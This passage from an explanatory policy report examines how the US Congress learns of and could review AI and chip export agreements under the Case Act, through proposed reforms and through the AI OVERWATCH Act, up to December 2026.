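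The ruling does not establish that the department broke the law, because at this stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. In assessing the delay, Boasberg gave most weight to the 120-day deadline. He thought the harm to Lawfare's reporting was fairly minor compared with harms in some other disclosure cases. The court still has to decide whether the act covers each named agreement and what the department must publish.

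The Congressional Research Service reported on 22 September 2026 that the department had published Case Act statements of legal authority online for every month from October 2023 to July 2026. It is unclear from this whether the texts Lawfare wants were also online.

None of the agreements that Boasberg described is about AI or chips, but his reasoning could apply to agreements that are. A news organisation that wants to read a chip agreement may now find it easier to get a case heard than a member of Congress would, if it can identify a particular text and plausibly argue that the deadline has passed. Boasberg accepted news reports about the missing agreements as enough at this stage of the case. However, other judges do not have to follow a district court's ruling, and the department could still show that an exemption applies.

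### AI and chip instruments on the published lists

Finding out whether the department has reported a particular AI deal takes some work. GAO found that the department spreads its Case Act material over four webpages, two of them for QNIs. It posts the texts of QNIs in one set of monthly files and their legal authority in another, 54 files in all by April 2026. Readers cannot search across the files by country or subject, so someone who does not know the month has to open every file, then match the text to its legal authority by Case Act number.

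The table compares the main AI and chip instruments with the list the department reported on 30 January 2026 and the QNIs that the Congressional Research Service names from other months. "Open" means the answer depends on another month's list, which may well include the instrument.

| Instrument | Report due by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding on military AI | October 2023 or later | Found |
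| UAE framework | 30 June 2025 | Open |
| British technology memorandum | 31 October 2025 | Open |
| Japanese investment memorandum | 31 October 2025 | Open |
| Technology memoranda with Japan and South Korea | 30 November 2025 | Open |
| South Korean investment memorandum | 31 December 2025 | Open |
| Pax Silica Declaration | 31 January 2026 | Not found on the January list, later lists open |
| Declaration on AI Opportunity | 31 July 2026, if signed in June | Open |
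| San Francisco Declaration | 31 December 2026 | Not yet due |

The State Department's January list has twelve instruments, none of them about AI or chips. Five concern the transfer of people to countries other than their own, and five concern health cooperation in Africa. The other two are a change to a memorandum with Guatemala on fighting crime and a joint fact sheet from a ministerial meeting with Australia.

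The department may have reported Pax Silica in a later month, as it has with many other texts. The January list, for example, includes a note from Guyana dated 25 November 2025, which should have been in the December report. Officials may instead have decided that the declaration did not qualify because its promises were so weak.

That second explanation would be hard to reconcile with the fact sheet from the Australian meeting. If a summary of talks with one ally could have a significant impact on foreign policy, a declaration by seven governments on the whole AI supply chain probably could too. The department also could not easily blame another agency for the omission, since it leads Pax Silica. But the practical loss would be small, because the declaration is public and the report would have added little beyond the standard statement of legal authority.

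The act could be more useful for the UAE framework, because the governments have probably not published all of it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee receives the monthly reports. Its ranking member, Gregory Meeks, and Sydney Kamlager-Dove asked in August 2026 for any agreements with the UAE on export controls, so Meeks had probably not seen a full text by then.

Their letter went to the commerce secretary, but the act gives special effect only to a letter to the secretary of state. If Meeks wrote to the State Department instead, a nonbinding framework would become a QNI regardless of how important officials thought it was. If the framework were binding, the department would have to report it as an international agreement. Either way, the committee would be entitled to the text unless the administration could show that the framework was exempt or that no written agreement existed.

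## Proposals to give legislatures more say

The Case Act lets congressional leaders and two committees see significant nonbinding instruments, but usually only after officials have signed them. Proposals range from fuller publication, which would place little burden on the executive, to a vote that could block an instrument. In December 2026 Congress was close to passing new limits on chip exports to China, though it was unclear whether they would include a vote on individual sales.

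### Fuller publication

The mildest proposals would close gaps in what agencies must report. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could write the factors for judging an instrument's significance into the Case Act itself. Those factors are now in a State Department regulation, so the department can rewrite the test it applies. Congress could also add factors, and an obvious one for chips would be whether the instrument describes how an agency will use its export licensing powers. Officials might word an instrument to fall outside a detailed list, so the act would also need a general test like the present one.

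Congress could narrow the exemption for defence and intelligence by requiring the State Department to report any defence or intelligence instrument that meets the significance test. Sensitive ones could go in the classified annex that the act already allows. The Defense Department would probably object to the volume, given the 6,000 documents it identified for Bradley and colleagues. But those are existing documents, not a year's output, and most would probably fail the test. The rest of the government reports about five instruments a month under the same test.

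In 1994, Congress let the State Department stop publishing kinds of agreements that interested few people, because the department lacked the staff to publish everything promptly. The department later listed sixteen exempt categories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part III)* (2023). The 2022 amendment replaced them with five exceptions. The same report warns that Congress needs enough staff of its own to review what it receives.

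A smaller reform would deal with instruments that agencies forget to report. The 2022 amendment already requires every agency that makes international instruments to appoint a chief international agreements officer. Congress could require that officer to confirm in writing that the agency has submitted everything. The auditors recommended that the State Department ask agencies for this confirmation, but it refused. Congress could also add the Senate banking committee to the list of recipients.

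Oral understandings are harder to cover than written ones. Congress could require officials to write down nonbinding oral understandings, as they already must with binding ones. Otherwise, stricter rules for written texts would give officials a reason to avoid writing promises down. But this requirement would work only if officials admitted making a promise. When a Dutch member of parliament asked about the 2023 understanding on chipmaking machines, the minister neither confirmed nor denied its existence.

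A duty to publish has an advantage over a duty to inform Congress, because outsiders may be able to enforce it in court, as Lawfare is trying to do. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that some courts require a plaintiff to show harm beyond being denied the information.

### Notice before signature

A legislature has the best chance of changing a text before ministers sign it. The Case Act's definition of a QNI already includes texts under negotiation, so Congress could require a summary of a planned chip agreement 30 days before signature without rewriting much of the act. Congress already receives notice of changes to export regulations, but there is no minimum notice period, and it could set one. With a 30-day minimum, the committees would have learned of the July 2026 rule on chips for the UAE by 10 June.

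Austria's parliament already receives this kind of notice for some texts. It learned of the European Commission's plan to discuss joining Pax Silica eleven weeks before EU ministers authorised the signature. But that notice came through the EU, which would not handle a memorandum that Austria negotiated alone.

Negotiators may speak less freely if they expect legislators to read their proposals, and a leak about planned export controls would let buyers stockpile. Confidential briefings like those in the Netherlands in December 2022 solve part of this problem, but Dutch ministers still did not tell members of parliament what the other governments wanted, which was probably the information members most needed.

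Confidential notice has a longer history in American arms sales. Khawam (2026) explains in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that the State Department has told committees informally about planned sales since 1976. Members' staff typically have 20 to 40 days to request classified briefings and raise concerns. If the chair or ranking member of a relevant committee places a "hold" on a sale, the department generally does not send Congress the formal notice until it has settled the matter with that member.

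No law requires the department to respect a hold, and in February 2025 the administration bypassed one to proceed with $8 billion of arms sales to Israel. Khawam thinks the practice has survived because it lets the executive avoid public fights that could embarrass a foreign partner, and lets Congress learn about sales without voting on each one. Fifty years of this practice suggest that confidential notice doesn't have to ruin negotiations, at least when the executive accepts that Congress should have a role.

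### A 30-day wait

Under a report-and-wait rule, an agreement cannot take effect until a fixed period after the legislature receives it. US civil nuclear cooperation agreements are already subject to such a waiting period in Congress. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, recommends using these rules more widely.

In Britain, after the Rwanda memorandum, the House of Lords International Agreements Committee proposed a similar wait of 21 sitting days. The government has since offered only to give Parliament information.

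Suppose the United States signs a chip memorandum on 2 March 2027, promising to approve a buyer's licences within 60 days of application, and the buyer applies on the day the memorandum takes effect. Under the present Case Act, the memorandum can take effect the day it is signed. Under a 30-day rule, officials would send Congress the text on 2 March and wait 30 days before the memorandum took effect.

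| Event | Present Case Act | 30-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Congress receives the text | By 30 April | 2 March |
| Memorandum becomes operative | 2 March | 1 April |
| Promised licences due | By 1 May | By 31 May |
| Public receives the text | By 30 June | By 30 July |

At present, Congress could receive the text one day before the licences were due. The waiting period would give members a month to study it. If they found that an annex let the buyer move chips to a subsidiary in a third country, they could ask for a narrower clause while the two governments could still change it easily. But the public might have to wait longer unless Congress also moved the publication deadline, which is 120 days after an instrument becomes operative.

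Blocking the memorandum by law within the month would be much harder. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. Congress would have to send him the bill by 18 March to leave even one day for overriding a veto before 1 April. Congress also usually recesses around Easter, which falls on 28 March in 2027. The wait would therefore mostly give members time to persuade officials.

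The rule would also have a large gap if it covered only the memorandum. The Commerce Department could approve the same licences on 3 March under its existing powers and say the approvals were unrelated to the memorandum. To prevent this, Congress would have to delay the licences too.

A waiting period would matter little for a data centre that takes years to build, but it could matter for a short truce. The American rule extending the truce with China in November 2026 came only days before the suspension ended. Officials had known of the extension for weeks, however, and could have met a 30-day deadline by preparing the rule sooner. A waiting period would probably need an exception for real emergencies, but presidents can apply such an exception too broadly. In 2019, the Trump administration used an emergency waiver to bypass Congress's review of arms sales to Saudi Arabia.

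### Stopping the money

Congress has twice tried to enforce its reporting rules by cutting off money. For fiscal years 1988 and 1989, and again from 2005 to 2007, it barred agencies from spending federal funds to carry out executive agreements that they had not reported on time. The bans had limited effect because each one stopped applying to an agreement as soon as Congress received the text, as the Cato Institute explains. Congress let both bans expire, and neither covered nonbinding instruments.

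The Cato Institute proposes that the funding restriction begin automatically when an agreement is not sent to Congress on time, and continue until Congress votes to waive it. Sending the text late would no longer be enough to lift the restriction, so the agency would have to persuade Congress to release the money. Currently, the spending continues unless Congress acts to stop it.

This would be a serious penalty for failures that are often clerical. At the rate of lateness the auditors found, a penalty covering both binding and nonbinding texts would have forced Congress to waive about five restrictions a month or let useful projects stop. Congress could reduce the number of restrictions by allowing a short grace period or applying the penalty only to instruments above a certain value.

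Spending limits also work better against some promises than others. They could stop a joint research programme or the Pax Silica Fund, but a chip licence costs the government almost nothing to issue. To block licences promised in an unreported memorandum, Congress would have to forbid officials to spend even their working time on them. The department might then dispute which licences the memorandum had influenced.

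### Why one house cannot veto a deal

A statute cannot let either house of Congress reject an instrument by majority vote, because the Supreme Court ruled out vetoes of this kind in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Congress had put them in many statutes, including some that presidents used to make executive agreements.

Jagdish Chadha had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired, and immigration officials decided not to deport him. The law let either house of Congress overrule such a decision, and in 1975 the House of Representatives did so. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional because, to change someone's legal rights or duties, Congress has to pass a measure through both houses and present it to the president, who may veto it. Blocking an export licence would have a similar legal effect on the company that applied for it.

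After the ruling, Congress either delegated powers again without the legislative veto or left old laws in force with the veto removed, according to the Cato Institute. A statute can still provide for a joint resolution of disapproval, because such a resolution passes both houses and goes to the president. But the president can veto it, and an override takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes. A one-house legislative veto needed only a simple majority in that house.

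Congress can avoid this problem by requiring approval. For example, it could bar the Commerce Department from exempting a country from licences for advanced AI chips until both houses have approved the exemption by law. The president would then need majorities in both houses, and opponents would not have to override a veto. The requirement would comply with *Chadha*, because the approval would itself be an act of Congress. But it would delay even exemptions that hardly anyone opposed, because leaders would have to find time for a vote.

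Congress would have a weaker legal case if it required a vote before the president could sign a nonbinding text. The State Department maintains that the president may decide the "form and manner" of diplomacy, and a law forbidding a joint statement of policy would probably be challenged in court. Congress has a clear constitutional power over foreign commerce, so it would be safer to require a vote on the licence, regulation or funding instead.

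South Korea's National Assembly kept a right of consent over investments that fail a commercial test. This limits the number of votes, but it leaves out profitable projects that are politically important. A vote on a nonbinding text need not take years. The EU Council approved Pax Silica about ten weeks after the first discussion, though ministers can act faster than most parliaments.

The House of Lords committee wanted the Rwanda deal to be a treaty. Requiring treaties would work less well for chip memoranda, because governments might respond by promising less.

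### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The most developed American proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, concerns exports and does not depend on whether the government has signed an international agreement. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in December 2025. The committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) argues that Congress has reviewed foreign arms sales since 1976 and should apply the same principle to chips that shift military power.

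The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) would require the Commerce Department to notify the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate banking committee at least 30 days before approving a licence to sell advanced AI chips to a buyer in China, Russia or another listed country. The committees would receive the application, including the number of chips, the end user and the licence conditions. The department would also have to certify that the buyer did not support a hostile country's armed forces and that the sale would not leave American customers short of chips.

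Congress could stop the sale by enacting a joint resolution within the 30 days. The bill gave such resolutions priority in both houses, so that leaders could not easily block a vote on them.

The mechanism changed as the bill moved through Congress. In April 2026 Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a Senate version with Elizabeth Warren and four other senators. That version, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), keeps the notice but does not provide for a resolution to block a licence. In June Mast offered the proposal as an amendment to the annual defence bill. His amendment, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), restores the resolution but not the priority procedure. The last row of the table is based on WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), which reproduces Banks's summary of the text in the Senate's defence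 bill.

| Version | Notice to Congress | Resolution to block a sale | Ban on the most advanced chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, December 2025 | 30 days | Yes, with priority | No |
| Senate bill, April 2026 | 30 days, or 60 in summer | No | Yes |
| House amendment, June 2026 | 30 days, or 60 in summer | Yes, without priority | Yes |
| Senate defence bill, July 2026 | Certification before approval | None mentioned | For 18 months |

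Under the June amendment, notices of proposed sales sent between 10 July and 7 September would start a 60-day wait, because Congress is away for much of the summer. But Congress would still have only 30 days to enact a resolution blocking a sale.

A vote to disapprove would seldom stop a sale. According to Khawam, members have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales under the law that Mast copied, and none has blocked a sale. The notice might still have an effect because the administration would have to defend each sale and might drop one likely to embarrass it.

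The ban would be much stronger while it lasted. It would cover chips more powerful than Nvidia's H200, such as its Blackwell models, and officials would have to refuse every licence to sell them to the listed countries. Congress would in effect vote once, when it passed the law, instead of needing a new majority to block each sale. If the administration promised Blackwell chips to China in a nonbinding understanding, it would have to get the law changed before it could license the sales.

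### Objections from the administration and the chip companies

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Mast's bill by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026, with one member voting present. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, objected to the bill. He replied "Correct" to a social media post that described it as an attack on the president's authority. He also argued that Chinese developers should depend on American chips, because a ban would help Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei to grow.

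The constitutional objection is fairly weak here, because the president's power over commercial exports comes largely from statutes. Khawam points out that Congress has tightened such controls before. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1999, it moved commercial satellites onto the list of defence goods and transferred control of their export from the Commerce Department to the State Department. The policy objection is harder to settle, because its strength depends on how quickly Chinese companies could replace the chips they were denied.

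Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed the bill, which would delay the company's sales of older chips and bar it from selling its best ones to China. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defence bill. Tiahrt (2026) argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that Congress should protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry. Mast accused Nvidia of fighting to sell millions of advanced chips to Chinese military companies.

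Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, worries instead that the ban could outlast the threats and technology it was based on, because Congress is slow to repeal laws. He would prefer to have the executive propose sales of the best chips and Congress review them, with informal holds but no emergency waiver. Supporters of a ban reply that this is too permissive, because Congress would usually have to override a veto to block a sale. The 18-month limit in the Senate's defence bill partly addresses Khawam's concern.

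### Where the bill stood in December 2026

By mid-July lawmakers had moved to add three export control measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing had denounced them (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The measures were the AI OVERWATCH Act, the MATCH Act on chipmaking machines, and the Chip Security Act, which is meant to make exported chips easier to track. Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year for more than half a century, so a measure that stays in the bill is very likely to become law.

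Congressional leaders can still remove a provision after one chamber has passed it. In 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act as part of its defence bill. The act would have made chip companies serve American customers before Chinese ones. Negotiators dropped it from the final bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it.

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate banking committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). A day later, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Scott's was the last approval needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the defense bill. The leaders had not yet released the final text. The reports described an 18-month ban on Blackwell-class chips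 but did not mention a resolution to block other sales.

Even the strongest version would not have given Congress a vote on the UAE framework, because the notice and the ban apply to sales to China and a few other named countries, but not the UAE. For most other destinations, the House and Senate bills would remove some licence requirements if approved American cloud companies keep ownership and control of the chips.
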